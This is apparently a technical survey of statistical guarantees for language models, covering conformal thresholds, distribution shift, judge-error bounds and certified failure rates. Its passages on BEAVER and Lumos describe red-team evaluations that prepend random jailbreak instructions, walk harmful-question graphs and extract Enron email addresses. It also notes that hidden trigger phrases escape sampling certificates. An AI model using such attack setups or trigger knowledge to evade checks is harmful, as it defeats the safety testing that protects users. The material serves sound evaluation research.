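The method needs a score $s(x,y)$ that is high when answer $y$ to question $x$ looks unlikely to the model, such as the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to $y$. The user computes the score of the correct answer on $n$ labelled calibration questions and sorts the results. For an error limit $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest score, where

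$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil.$$

For a new question, the wrapped model returns every answer that scores no higher than the threshold. This set contains the correct answer with probability at least $1-\alpha$ if the $n+1$ questions are exchangeable, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable.

The proof in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) uses ranks. If there are no ties, the new question's score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to $n+1$ among all the scores. It is at or below the threshold exactly when it is among the $k$ smallest, which happens with probability $k/(n+1) \ge 1-\alpha$. Ties can only raise this probability.

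With 99 calibration questions and a 10% limit, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. Suppose that score corresponds to a probability of 15%. If the model gives the four options of a new question 70%, 20%, 6% and 4%, the set contains the first two, the only ones above 15%. With fewer than nine calibration questions, $k$ exceeds $n$ and the only valid set contains all the options.

The 90% coverage is an average over both calibration samples and new questions. Across calibration samples of size 99, the true coverage has a standard deviation of about three percentage points.

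Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the method to other losses. Let $L_i(\lambda)$ be the loss on question $i$, between 0 and $B$, when the model operates at strictness $\lambda$. The loss must never rise as $\lambda$ rises. The user picks the smallest $\lambda$ for which

$$\frac{L_1(\lambda)+\dots+L_n(\lambda)+B}{n+1} \le \alpha,$$

and the expected loss on the next question is then at most $\alpha$. The extra $B$ treats the new question as if it had the worst possible loss.

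For a model that may abstain, the loss could be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right answer or an abstention. The rule then allows up to nine wrong answers on 99 calibration questions. But this limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, so a model that answers a fifth of the questions and gets half of those wrong would still meet a 10% limit.

Most users care more about the error rate among the answers they receive. A stricter threshold can raise that rate, because it may remove more right answers than wrong ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their rule may fail almost completely for losses that can rise in this way. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) restores a guarantee when the calibration sample is large enough for the number of thresholds the user tries.

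Another option is to compute a Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the error rate among answered questions, for each candidate threshold, and to use the loosest threshold whose limit is below $\alpha$. Here is an example with 300 calibration questions:

| Questions answered | Wrong answers | Error rate | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 4% | 8.9% |
| 200 | 12 | 6% | 9.5% |
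| 300 | 24 | 8% | 11.1% |

For a 10% limit, the rule picks the threshold at which the model answers 200 questions.

### A threshold that failed when the prompt changed

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to ARC Challenge, a set of 1,172 multiple-choice science questions. The score was the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to its chosen option. The limit on risk, defined as the error rate among answered questions, was 10% at 95% confidence.

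They set the threshold with a standard prompt template, then kept it while switching to two others, one with formal academic phrasing and one that asked the model to reason step by step. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with the original threshold and with one recalibrated on the new template.

| Template | Error, original threshold | Answered | Error, recalibrated | Answered |
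|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.3% | 86.9% | 7.3% | 86.9% |
| Formal | 7.8% | 90.0% | 7.8% | 90.0% |
| Reasoning | 20.3% | 67.4% | 6.7% | 36.0% |

With the reasoning template, the error rate was twice the limit. Recalibration brought it down to 6.7%, but the model then answered only about a third of the questions.

Salem and colleagues attribute the failure to Qwen's probabilities, which were more spread out under reasoning prompts and so raised its scores. Higher scores alone would only make the model abstain more often. But wrong answers rose from about 6% of all questions to 14%, so the score must also have become a worse guide to which answers were right.

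Error moved in the opposite direction for the other two models tested. Under reasoning prompts, the original threshold gave error rates of 4.3% for Llama-3.1-8B and 4.8% for Gemma-3-4B. The threshold had become too strict, and recalibration let each model answer about 11 more of every 100 questions. A user therefore can't predict from one model whether a new template will make an old threshold unsafe or too strict for another.

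The guarantee was already weaker than stated before any change of template. Across 500 random splits of the questions, Qwen's measured error exceeded 10% in 11% of the splits, when the guarantee allowed at most 5%. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration sample, but the Clopper–Pearson limit already allows for sample size. A likelier cause is that they tried 100 thresholds and kept the loosest that passed, without correcting for the number of attempts. In the 300-question example, no threshold would pass if the 5% failure probability were divided among the three. Another cause is that the error on a finite test set can exceed 10% by chance even when the true rate is lower.

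Recalibration needs labelled answers collected under the new conditions. At a 10% limit and 95% confidence, even a threshold that produces no errors needs at least 29 answered questions to pass. When Salem and colleagues calibrated Llama for ARC from scratch, it answered none of the questions with 25 labelled examples, 28% with 50, 56% with 100 and 70% with 500.

The labels must also be accurate. Randomly flipping 10% of them cut the share of questions that Qwen answered from 85% to 8.5%, though the error rate stayed low. Random flips mostly mark right answers as wrong, which makes the threshold stricter. A grader who tends to accept wrong answers would make the threshold too loose, but the experiment did not test that case.

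### Reweighting the calibration questions

If only the mix of questions changes, the user can correct for it without new labels. Tibshirani and colleagues give each calibration question a weight $w(x)$, the number of times more common such a question is on the target than on the source. For a new question $x$, calibration question $i$ counts for a share

$$\frac{w(X_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(X_j) + w(x)}$$

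of the total, and the new question's own share goes to an infinitely high score. The threshold is the score at which the accumulated shares reach $1-\alpha$. Under covariate shift, coverage on the target is again at least $1-\alpha$.

They tested this on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections. Intervals designed for 90% coverage covered only 82.2% of cases after an artificial shift, and 90.8% once the known weights were applied. Coverage also varied more from one trial to another, because the weights make the sample effectively smaller. A common approximation for its effective size is

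$$\frac{\big(\sum_i w(X_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i w(X_i)^2}.$$

Suppose the calibration set has 200 easy, 200 medium and 200 hard questions, while the target distribution is half hard, a third medium and a sixth easy. The weights are then 1.5 for hard questions, 1 for medium and 0.5 for easy, and the weighted sample is equivalent to about 514 unweighted questions.

Guarantees for one particular calibration sample can be much more pessimistic. In an example from *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026), a rare group becomes 21 times more common and every other input has a weight of about 0.99. Bounds that depend on the largest weight divide the effective sample size by 21, while the approximation above reduces it by only about a sixth.

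The user rarely knows the weights. A classifier trained to separate source questions from unlabelled target questions can estimate them, but errors in the estimate weaken the guarantee. The source must also contain every kind of input that appears in the target, as *KMM-CP* (2026) notes. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes similar weights for label shift.

Weighting would not have prevented the prompt-template failure. If the template counts as part of the input, the calibration sample contains nothing like the new inputs, so there are no usable weights. If only the question counts, the input distribution is the same as before, so every weight is 1 and the threshold does not change, even though the new template changed how the model's scores related to its errors.

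### Allowing for a shift of a chosen size

A user who cannot describe the shift can instead make the threshold strict enough for every target within some distance of the source. Cauchois and colleagues prove that for many f-divergences this only requires taking a higher quantile of the calibration scores. For the $\chi^2$-divergence, which is half the average squared difference between the likelihood ratio and 1, the required level $\beta$ solves

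$$\beta - \sqrt{2r\,\beta(1-\beta)} = 1-\alpha,$$

where $r$ is the largest divergence allowed. With $r = 0.05$ and a 10% limit, $\beta$ is 96.1%, so with 99 calibration questions the user takes the 97th smallest score instead of the 90th. A shift of this size corresponds to two equally common kinds of question moving from 50/50 to about 66/34.

Only the distribution of the scores has to stay within the chosen divergence. This is weaker than requiring the questions themselves to be similar, because very different sets of questions can produce similar scores. The user still has to choose $r$, and Cauchois and colleagues call their own method for estimating a plausible value heuristic.

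A small change to every score can still be a very large shift by this measure. *Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) handles such changes with a two-part distance. As *When Environments Shift* (2026) explains, all but a share $\rho$ of the probability may move by at most $\varepsilon$, and the rest may move anywhere. When the scores shift this way, the threshold becomes the $1-\alpha+\rho$ quantile plus $\varepsilon$, because a target score can exceed its matching source score by more than $\varepsilon$ in at most a share $\rho$ of cases. With 99 calibration questions, $\rho$ at 5% and $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, the user would take the 95th smallest score and add 0.2.

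Both methods guarantee that a set of answers contains the right one, but neither limits the error rate among the questions a model chooses to answer. The total variation bound still applies to the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly, if the new question is independent of the calibration sample. The bound that Angelopoulos and colleagues give for arbitrary shifts is much looser in this case, because it adds the distance once for each calibration example. With 586 examples, a distance of 0.002 is enough to make it vacuous.

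*C-RAG* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) applies Weber and colleagues' Hellinger theorem to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up relevant texts and adds them to the model's prompt. It defines risk as 1 minus ROUGE-L, a measure of how much the output overlaps with a reference text. The certificate limits the average risk. The printed theorem seems to limit the risk of each response, but the results it builds on concern averages. If the average risk is 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the limit is 0.57 at a Hellinger distance of 0.1 and 0.65 at 0.2, before the allowance for sampling error.

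The method can also select settings, such as how many texts to retrieve. It tests each setting against a risk limit and divides the failure probability by the number of settings tried. The ARC experiment lacks this correction.

In tests with Llama-2-7b on four text-generation datasets, the measured risks stayed within the limits, and the limits remained informative up to a distance of 0.2. The tests simulated shift by reweighting existing examples, so they included no new kinds of prompt. In the template experiment, Qwen's shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions changed by a Hellinger distance of about 0.21. The full shift was at least that large, so a certificate for distance 0.2 would not have covered it.

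C-RAG includes a proof that retrieval lowers the certified risk, but the proof is not black-box. It assumes a single-layer transformer and treats each retrieved example as one token.

### Adjusting the threshold from feedback

If the user learns after each answer whether it was right, they can adjust the threshold as prompts shift. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, tightens the threshold after an error and loosens it slightly after a success. The long-run error rate then approaches the target however the data change, but many errors may occur before the average returns to the target.

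Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, want the error rate among released answers to stay near the limit at every moment. Their method keeps an imaginary gambler's wealth for each of 15 candidate thresholds. The gambler starts with 1 and bets that the threshold is safe. For threshold $q$, the wealth after $t$ questions is

$$E_t(q) = \prod_{i=1}^{t}\big(1-\lambda_i X_i(q)\big),$$

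where $\lambda_i$ is the size of the bet. $X_i(q)$ is $1-\alpha$ if the model would have answered question $i$ wrongly under that threshold, $-\alpha$ if it would have answered correctly and 0 if it would have abstained. As long as the threshold is unsafe, the expected wealth cannot grow. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches $1/\delta_q$ is then at most $\delta_q$. The method certifies a threshold once its wealth reaches this level and uses the loosest certified one.

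Certification can be slow. With a 10% error limit, 15 thresholds and $\delta_q = 1/600$, the wealth has to reach 600, which takes about 520 correct answers in a row under Khosravi and Huo's betting rule. They shorten the wait by starting with labelled calibration questions.

The method works with a service that returns only text. Khosravi and Huo ask each question five times, take the most common answer and use the level of agreement to compute the score. But the guarantee has several conditions:

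- A verifier must judge the model's proposed answers even when the model abstains. A variant checks only a random sample of them, which slows certification.
- More confident answers must be more reliable on average.
- A safe threshold must stay safe, or the user must specify how much it may drift.

Under these conditions, the error rate among released answers is at most $\alpha$ plus a margin that shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the number of answers. This bound holds at all times simultaneously with probability at least $1-2\delta$, where $\delta$ is the failure probability the user chooses.

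The method is useful mainly when the verifier finishes checking an answer after the operator has sent it. If the verifier were fast enough to finish first, the operator could simply withhold every answer that failed.

Khosravi and Huo tested it on 16 shifted streams of medical and mathematical questions, each repeated ten times. They created the shifts by reordering the questions according to the model's confidence. In the table, a violation means that the error rate among released answers exceeded the limit during the stream.

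| Method | Settings with a violation | Settings with no answers | Violations in 160 streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal Selective Acting | 0 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 0 |
| Conformal risk control | 4 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 36 |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 15 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 135 |
| Always answering | 16 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 160 |

The new method never broke the limit, but it answered no questions in nine of the 16 settings, which contradicts the paper's claim that it kept answering in every setting. It did better in five other tests, in which Khosravi and Huo kept training the language model as the questions came in. In these tests it answered at least half of the questions, with no violations in 100 streams. Adaptive conformal inference looks worse here partly because its guarantee covers only the long-run average.

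Reordering a stream does not change its questions or prompts, so these tests do not show what would happen if the template changed. The basic version never withdraws a certificate, so it would keep using a threshold that a new template had made unsafe. Another version restarts at preset times and needs about 100 to 400 questions to recertify each time. An operator who controls the template knows when it changes and can recalibrate before using the new one. A customer may not know when the provider changes the model or adds hidden instructions.

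### Subgroups that the average hides

Even without a shift, a limit on the average error can hide a much higher rate in one group. Suppose 80% of the questions that the clinic's model answers are in English, with a 5% error rate, and 20% are in Spanish, with a 30% error rate. The average is 10%. If the Spanish share doubles, the average rises to 15%, even though the error rate in each language stays the same.

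Salem and colleagues tested the effect of a shift in difficulty on ARC by dividing the questions into easy, medium and hard. They calibrated on equal shares of each, then tested on a mix in which half the questions were hard. With a single threshold, Qwen's error rate exceeded the 10% limit in 47% of trials and Llama's in 32%. With a separate threshold for each difficulty level, neither model's error rate exceeded the limit in any trial. If every group's error rate is at most 10%, the average stays at or below 10% however the mix of groups changes.

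They had defined difficulty by the same score that the threshold used, which could have exaggerated the effect. When they defined difficulty by another model's score, the single threshold still failed in 31% of trials for Qwen and 36% for Llama.

Their own method calibrates thresholds jointly for the whole population and for each group, dividing the failure probability among them. With the original mix of questions, it reduced the share of trials in which Qwen exceeded the limit from 11% to zero, but Qwen then answered 48% of the questions instead of 85%. Most of the protection came from answering fewer questions. A single threshold, set so that Qwen answered the same number of questions, protected the groups about as well, though finding it required knowing how many questions Qwen would answer under the group method.

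More groups require more labels. With five groups and a total failure probability of 5%, each group needs at least 44 answered calibration questions without an error to meet a 10% limit. The user also has to name the groups in advance, so the guarantee doesn't cover a group that nobody thought of. A group can also meet the limit because the model answers almost none of its questions, so the clinic would need to track both how often the model abstains for Spanish speakers and how often it is wrong.

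## Certified failure rates of language models over chosen prompts

Sampling can also certify how often a language model fails as supplied, with no threshold or other wrapper. Suppose the clinic's rented model answers patients' questions, and the clinic counts an answer as a failure if it contains dangerous advice. The clinic can certify an upper limit on the failure rate in four steps:

1. Define a distribution of prompts, either by collecting real questions or by writing a program that generates them.
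2. Draw prompts from it independently and send each one to the model once.
3. Have a judge mark each answer as a pass or a failure. The judge may be a person, a fixed rule or another model.
4. Compute a Clopper–Pearson limit from the number of failures.

This needs only the model's text. SmoothLLM alters prompts to stop attacks, whereas this procedure only measures the model.

### What no failures in 3,000 prompts proves

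If the judge finds no failures in 3,000 prompts, the limit at 95% confidence is

$$1-0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.1\%.$$

One failure would raise the upper limit to 0.16%, and three would raise it to 0.26%. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the two-sided version, which divides the 5% chance of error between a lower and an upper limit. With no failures in 3,000 prompts, this version gives an upper limit of 0.12%.

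If none of the $n$ tested prompts produces a failure, the one-sided upper limit on the failure rate is roughly $3/n$, so proving a rate below one in a million would take about three million prompts. A limit of 0.1% may also be too weak for the clinic, because if its patients ask 10,000 questions a day, a rate at that limit would mean ten dangerous answers daily.

The failure rate is an average over both the prompts and the model's own randomness. A rate of 0.1% could mean that every prompt fails once in a thousand tries, or that one prompt in a thousand always fails. An attacker who finds a prompt that always fails can make the model fail every time. A hidden trigger phrase that the prompt distribution almost never produces would not show up in the failure rate.

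Repeated answers to the same prompt are not independent, so sending 30 prompts 100 times each may amount to only 30 independent trials. With no failures in 30 trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is 9.5%.

### Writing the prompt distribution as a program

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for defining prompt distributions. A Lumos program starts from a graph whose nodes and edges carry text. It draws nodes at random, with weights the programmer chooses, and inserts their text into a template to form a prompt. It then sends the prompt to the model and passes the answer to a judge. Lumos repeats this as often as the user asks and computes the confidence interval.

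One example uses PrimeKG, a medical graph with over 100,000 nodes and about four million edges. The program draws a drug, then a disease that the drug treats, then a disease for which the drug is contraindicated. It then writes a question with four options, asking which drug treats the first disease and is contraindicated for the second.

Graphs can also describe conversations, with each node a question that seeks harmful information and edges connecting questions with similar meanings. The program draws a starting question and then moves to a neighbouring one at each turn, so the conversation stays coherent. The model passes only if all its answers are safe. In an adaptive version, the program moves closer to a harmful goal when the model complies and further away when it refuses.

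The confidence interval is valid only if the runs are independent and identically distributed. Lumos therefore starts every run from the same state and requires judges and other tools to keep no memory between runs. A language model used as a judge needs a new session for each run. The tools also have to stay the same, so updating the judge during the test would invalidate the interval.

These rules cannot ensure that the program produces a sensible test. In the paper's full version of the medical program, the correct drug is always option A, so a model that answered "A" every time would pass every test. The paper's plain-language description of the same test does shuffle the options. The certified rate may also be very different from the rate on patients' actual questions if the program draws all drugs with equal probability, because a drug that almost nobody takes then counts as much as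 aspirin.

### Driving questions in sun and rain

Chaudhary and colleagues used Lumos to test two vision-language models, which answer questions about images. A driving simulator produced scenes from the driver's point of view, in clear weather or heavy rain. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the share of correct answers. They report using 200 images per test.

| Question | Llava-1.5, clear | Llava-1.5, rain | Qwen2-VL, clear | Qwen2-VL, rain |
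|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a right turn possible? | 89–96% | 50–62% | 78–88% | 3–10% |
| Is it necessary to stop here? | 19–30% | 58–71% | 49–61% | 79–90% |
| Does a building block the route? | 58–73% | 48–63% | 76–88% | 81–91% |

(Some of the tests may have used more images. The paper gives an accuracy of 83.2% for Qwen2-VL's right turns in clear weather, which is impossible with 200 images but corresponds to 208 out of 250.)

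The largest change is in Qwen2-VL's answers about right turns, which were mostly correct in clear weather and almost always wrong in rain. The turn was always possible in these scenes, so the wrong answer was "no". In the example Chaudhary and colleagues print, the model advises against turning because visibility is poor. They call this a critical safety failure, but an overcautious answer is much less dangerous than one that leads to a collision.

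Llava's answers about stopping are more worrying. The program placed a barrier ahead in about half the scenes, so always giving the same answer would be right about half the time. In clear weather, Llava was right in at most 30% of cases, and in one case it described the road as clear when a barrier was directly ahead.

Both models have seven billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about current models. The figures also apply only to scenes that these programs generate, because scenes from real streets follow a different distribution even if they look similar.

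### Bounding the risk of a single prompt

A single answer to each prompt does not reveal how likely that prompt is to cause a failure. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, bound this probability without sampling. A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and the probability of a whole response is the product of these:

$$\mu(t_1\dots t_m) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} p(t_i \mid x, t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}),$$

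where $x$ is the prompt. BEAVER builds a tree of possible responses and always continues from the most probable one that it has not yet settled. When a response is complete, a judge marks it. The total probability of the failures found so far is a lower bound on the failure probability. Adding the probability of everything still unsettled gives an upper bound.

In the paper's worked example, a toy model answers a request to list the files in a folder, and any command that deletes files counts as a failure. After eight runs of the model, harmless responses account for 58% of the probability and a deletion command for 9%, while the remaining 33% is unsettled. The failure probability is therefore between 9% and 42%. This interval has no confidence level because it comes from adding known probabilities.

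Wadhwa and colleagues then combined these bounds with sampling. They drew 300 prompts for each of three tasks, which tested whether models revealed email addresses, wrote insecure code or produced toxic text. Each prompt was a request preceded by a random set of jailbreak instructions. They called a prompt risky if BEAVER proved that its failure probability was above 10%. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the share of prompts that BEAVER would prove risky.

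| Model | Email addresses | Insecure code | Toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2–56.8% | 29.0–40.0% | 13.8–22.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.6–54.1% | 33.4–44.8% | 90.3–96.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48.2–59.7% | 34.4–45.8% | 83.0–90.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 46.5–58.1% | 27.1–37.9% | 25.8–36.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 44.5–56.1% | 45.9–57.4% | 89.5–95.6% |

The lower ends are also valid limits on the true share of risky prompts, but the upper ends are not, because BEAVER leaves many prompts undecided. On the coding task, it proved 103 of the 300 prompts risky for Qwen3-4B and 54 safe, and left the other 143 undecided, so the true share of risky prompts in that sample could be anywhere from 34% to 82%.

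BEAVER needs the model's next-token probabilities after any partial response, so Wadhwa and colleagues say it does not apply to models available only through an interface. A service that returned the top few probabilities and let the user supply the start of a response might allow looser bounds, since BEAVER can count any missing probability as unsettled. Response length also limits BEAVER, because the number of possible responses grows very quickly with length. The responses in these tests had at most 16 or 32 tokens. For models that reason before answering, Wadhwa and colleagues sampled the reasoning and bounded only the answer. With one such model, nine of ten coding prompts were risky after some chains of reasoning and safe after others.

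On toxic text, BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a sampling method did, with fewer runs of the model. But the sampling method also had to prove each verdict with certainty, by adding up the probabilities of the distinct responses it drew. Sampling can work much better if the user accepts a confidence level instead. For example, if 7 of 10 sampled responses fail, the prompt's failure probability is at least 39% with 95% confidence, and calculating this requires only the text of the responses, not their probabilities. BEAVER is more useful when failures are rare, or when the user wants a verdict that does not depend on chance.

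Nazeri and colleagues focus on rare failures. If a sample contains no harmful response, the Clopper–Pearson lower limit is zero, even if the model can produce one. They instead search the tree for harmful responses and add up the probabilities of those they find to get a lower bound. They guide the search with a direction in the model's internal activations that is associated with harmful text. A poor guide doesn't make the bound false, because the sum includes only responses that the judge has marked as harmful. The method therefore needs internal activations as well as token probabilities, and it can prove that a prompt is unsafe but not that it is safe. In a comparison by Wadhwa and colleagues, it proved fewer prompts risky than BEAVER did on both tasks.

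### A privacy certificate and its puzzle

Chaudhary and colleagues used an earlier version of BEAVER to certify privacy. They took ten prompts that ask for an email address from the Enron corpus, a public collection of a failed company's emails, and put 50 random combinations of jailbreak instructions before each. BEAVER bounded the probability of a leak for every combination. Because these values are probabilities and not passes or failures, Clopper–Pearson does not apply. They used the empirical Bernstein inequality, which subtracts the following margin from the average lower bound:

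$$S\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

Here $S$ is the standard deviation of the $n$ values, and $\delta$ is 0.025 because the 5% failure probability is split evenly between a lower and an upper bound.

The certified lower limit on Qwen3-4B's probability of revealing an address averaged 24% over the ten prompts. It was 79% for three prompts and zero for the other seven. With 50 values, the last term of the margin is 0.209 even if all the values are equal, so 79% is the highest limit the method could have given. The model was therefore almost certain to reveal an address on those three prompts, whichever instructions came first. The average limit was also 24% without any jailbreak instructions, so the instructions did not cause the leaks. They did affect Llama-3.2-3B, which had certified leaks on four prompts with the instructions and on none without them.

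These results are hard to reconcile with another test in the same paper. When Chaudhary and colleagues sampled one answer per prompt, the certified share of safe answers was 94–99% for both models. They attribute the difference to how the models choose tokens. But if nearly every possible answer to three of the ten prompts counts as a leak, choosing tokens differently cannot make those answers safe. More likely, the two tests used different definitions of a leak.

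### When the judge is wrong

A sampling certificate limits how often the judge reports a failure, which may not be how often the model fails. If the judge is wrong on at most a share $e$ of the answers, then

$$\text{true failure rate} \;\le\; \text{reported failure rate} + e.$$

With no failures found in 3,000 prompts and a judge that errs on 2% of answers, the upper limit on the failure rate is 2.1%, rather than the 0.1% it would be if the judge made no errors. Testing more prompts would barely lower the 2.1% limit.

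Even with a consistent judge, the number of failures depends on how failure is defined. For toxic text, Wadhwa and colleagues used a classifier that scores each response from 0 to 1. In an earlier version of their test, with 318 prompts, raising the threshold for "toxic" from 0.4 to 0.8 reduced the number of risky prompts for Llama-3.1-8B from 243 to 201.

Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, certify the judge itself. They adapt an existing safety classifier to labelled examples and bound its error on new ones. Training examples are normally not a fair test of a model, because it may have memorised them. PAC-Bayes theory allows the bound to use them, but adds a penalty for the complexity of the adaptation. The penalty is small for an adaptation that takes only a few bits to write down, because it cannot have memorised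 much.

Let $\hat r$ be the judge's error on $n$ labelled examples and $K$ the number of bits needed to describe the adaptation. With probability at least $1-\beta$, the true error $r$ satisfies

$$\hat r\ln\frac{\hat r}{r} + (1-\hat r)\ln\frac{1-\hat r}{1-r} \;\le\; \frac{K\ln 2 + \ln\frac{2+\sqrt{2n}}{\beta}}{n}.$$

The certificate is the largest $r$ for which this holds. Lamb and colleagues shrink $K$ by training as little as one number per layer, storing it in two bits and using a single scale for all layers. For a judge with eight billion parameters, the adaptation then takes 80 bits, plus a few to mark its length. If such a judge errs on 10% of the examples, its certified error is about 27% with 792 examples and 10.7% with 300,567.

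They tested five judges on four datasets. LoRA, a common way to adapt language models, needs far longer descriptions, and its certificates were vacuous in every case. The compact adaptations gave useful certificates. On BeaverTails, the largest dataset, their certified error was between 16.9% and 22.6%, depending on the judge. The compact judges were 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points less accurate there than the LoRA judges.

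Someone with 792 labelled examples may do better by training the judge on half of them and testing it on the rest. If the judge errs on about 10% of the test half, Clopper–Pearson bounds its error rate at about 13%, compared with 27% from the PAC-Bayes bound. Clopper–Pearson also needs only the judge's verdicts. The PAC-Bayes approach makes more sense when labels are so scarce that training on half of them would make the judge noticeably worse.

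None of these certified errors is low enough to support a claim that the failure rate is at most 0.1%. If a judge has a certified error of 16.9% and reports no failures, the clinic can only claim a failure rate of at most about 17%, however many prompts it tests. To claim 0.1%, it would need specialists to check about 3,000 answers themselves.

### When a certificate expires

A failure rate depends on the model's weights, its system prompt (the standing instructions that precede each conversation), the way it selects tokens, and the distribution of users' prompts. Lamb and colleagues' guarantee holds only if all four stay fixed between certification and use. The same condition applies to certificates for the model's own failure rate. A new version could fail on every prompt that the old one passed, so a sample tested on the old version puts no limit on the new version's failure rate.

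Changing the decoding setting can greatly change a model's failure rate, even with the same weights. Suppose a model gives one harmful answer a probability of 5% and spreads the rest over thousands of harmless ones. If it samples its answers, it fails 5% of the time. If the operator switches to greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, it may give the harmful answer every time. The switch can also help. For Qwen3-4B on the coding task, Wadhwa and colleagues found 103 risky and 53 safe prompts with ordinary sampling, and 85 risky and 215 safe ones with greedy decoding. Most of the newly safe prompts had been undecided under sampling.

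Very low failure rates are especially sensitive to changes in the distribution. If the clinic has certified a rate of 0.1% and the combined distribution of prompts and answers then shifts by a Hellinger distance of 0.1, the bound from Weber and colleagues rises to 3.0%, thirty times the original rate.

After a change, the clinic has to run the test again. It can reuse the same 3,000 prompts if nobody has used them to improve the new version. If the provider has trained the model on its failures from the first test, the model may pass those prompts and still fail on similar ones. New prompts avoid this problem, and a program like those in Lumos can generate them with almost no effort, but judging the answers again takes much more.

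### A bound that holds for every prompt

*Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) bounds the probability that a model gives any particular off-topic answer, whatever the prompt, so the guarantee does not depend on a prompt distribution. A clinic might use such a bound to stop people from getting its health assistant to write essays or help with tax fraud.

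Their wrapper, VALID, compares the main model $L$ with a small guide model $G$, which the user trains only on text about the intended topic. The guide never sees the prompt. VALID works as follows:

1. The main model generates an answer $y$ of $N$ tokens to the prompt $x$.
2. The wrapper returns the answer if $L(y\mid x) \le 2^{kN}G(y)$, where $L(y\mid x)$ and $G(y)$ are the probabilities that the two models give it and $k$ is a limit chosen by the user.
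3. Otherwise the main model tries again, up to $T$ times in total. If every attempt fails the test, the wrapper declines to answer.

The wrapped model $M$ then satisfies, for every prompt $x$,

$$M(y\mid x) \;\le\; T\cdot 2^{kN}\cdot G(y).$$

The proof first bounds a single attempt. The main model produces $y$ with probability $L(y\mid x)$, and the wrapper returns it only if that probability is at most $2^{kN}G(y)$, so each attempt returns $y$ with probability at most $2^{kN}G(y)$. There are at most $T$ attempts, which gives the factor $T$. The bound holds even if an attacker chooses a prompt that raises $L(y\mid x)$, because $G(y)$ does not depend on the prompt.

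In one of the paper's examples, the main model gives each token a probability of 0.1, and the guide gives each token 0.05 in an on-topic answer and 0.01 in an off-topic one. With $k=2$, the wrapper accepts an answer if the main model's probability is at most four times the guide's per token, so it accepts the on-topic answer and rejects the off-topic one. For an off-topic answer of 20 tokens, the bound is $T \times 0.04^{20}$, or about $T \times 10^{-28}$.

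That number is less impressive than it looks, because any particular 20-token answer is unlikely and there are a vast number of off-topic ones. The certificate does not usefully limit their total probability. Summing the bounds over all off-topic answers of 20 tokens gives $T \times 2^{40}$ times the total probability that the guide gives them. Since $2^{40}$ is about a trillion, the sum is informative only if the guide goes off topic less than once in a trillion answers. Emde and colleagues recognise that the sum is impractical to compute and instead report the largest bound over a finite list of off-topic answers.

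They suggest that an operator who handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one answer from such a list per year should aim for a bound of about $10^{-9}$. This is enough if the list contains only one answer, but with a thousand answers, each would need a bound of about $10^{-12}$.

The bound also doesn't depend on the main model. A provider could replace the model or change its system prompt, and the certificate would still hold as long as the guide, $k$ and $T$ stayed the same. The certificate does require the service to report the true probability of each answer under the settings it actually uses, so the answer's text alone is not enough. But the user needs only the probabilities of the tokens in the answer, which is much less than BEAVER requires.

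The wrapper refuses some good answers. A smaller $k$ gives a stronger bound but more refusals, while a larger $T$ gives the model more chances to answer but weakens the bound in proportion. Emde and colleagues tested the method on Shakespeare, computer science news and medical questions, and report tight bounds with little extra refusal. The risk of refusing a good answer is greatest when the answer depends heavily on the question. If a patient asks about a rare drug, the main model is likely to repeat its name, but the guide does not receive the question and may give that name a very low probability, so the wrapper could refuse a correct answer. The wrapper could also accept dangerous medical advice, because the guide measures only whether an answer resembles text on the right topic.

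## What queries alone cannot establish

Smoothing certifies only the smoothed model's robustness to small input changes. Whether queries alone can certify the base model depends on what the tester already knows about it.

### Models that a few queries can certify

Ashtiani and colleagues assume that the tester knows what kind of model it is, for example one that separates two classes with a straight line, but not which line. Let $U(x)$ be the set of versions of $x$ that an attacker may use, including $x$ itself, and let $y$ be the true label. The robust loss of a model $h$ is the share of examples that it gets wrong or that an attacker can make it get wrong:

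$$R_U(h) = \Pr\big(\text{some } z \in U(x) \text{ has } h(z)\neq y\big).$$

A class of models is certifiable if a tester can estimate this loss to within any chosen margin, at any chosen confidence level, from a limited number of examples and queries. The limit may depend on the margin and the confidence level, but must be the same for every model in the class and every distribution of examples.

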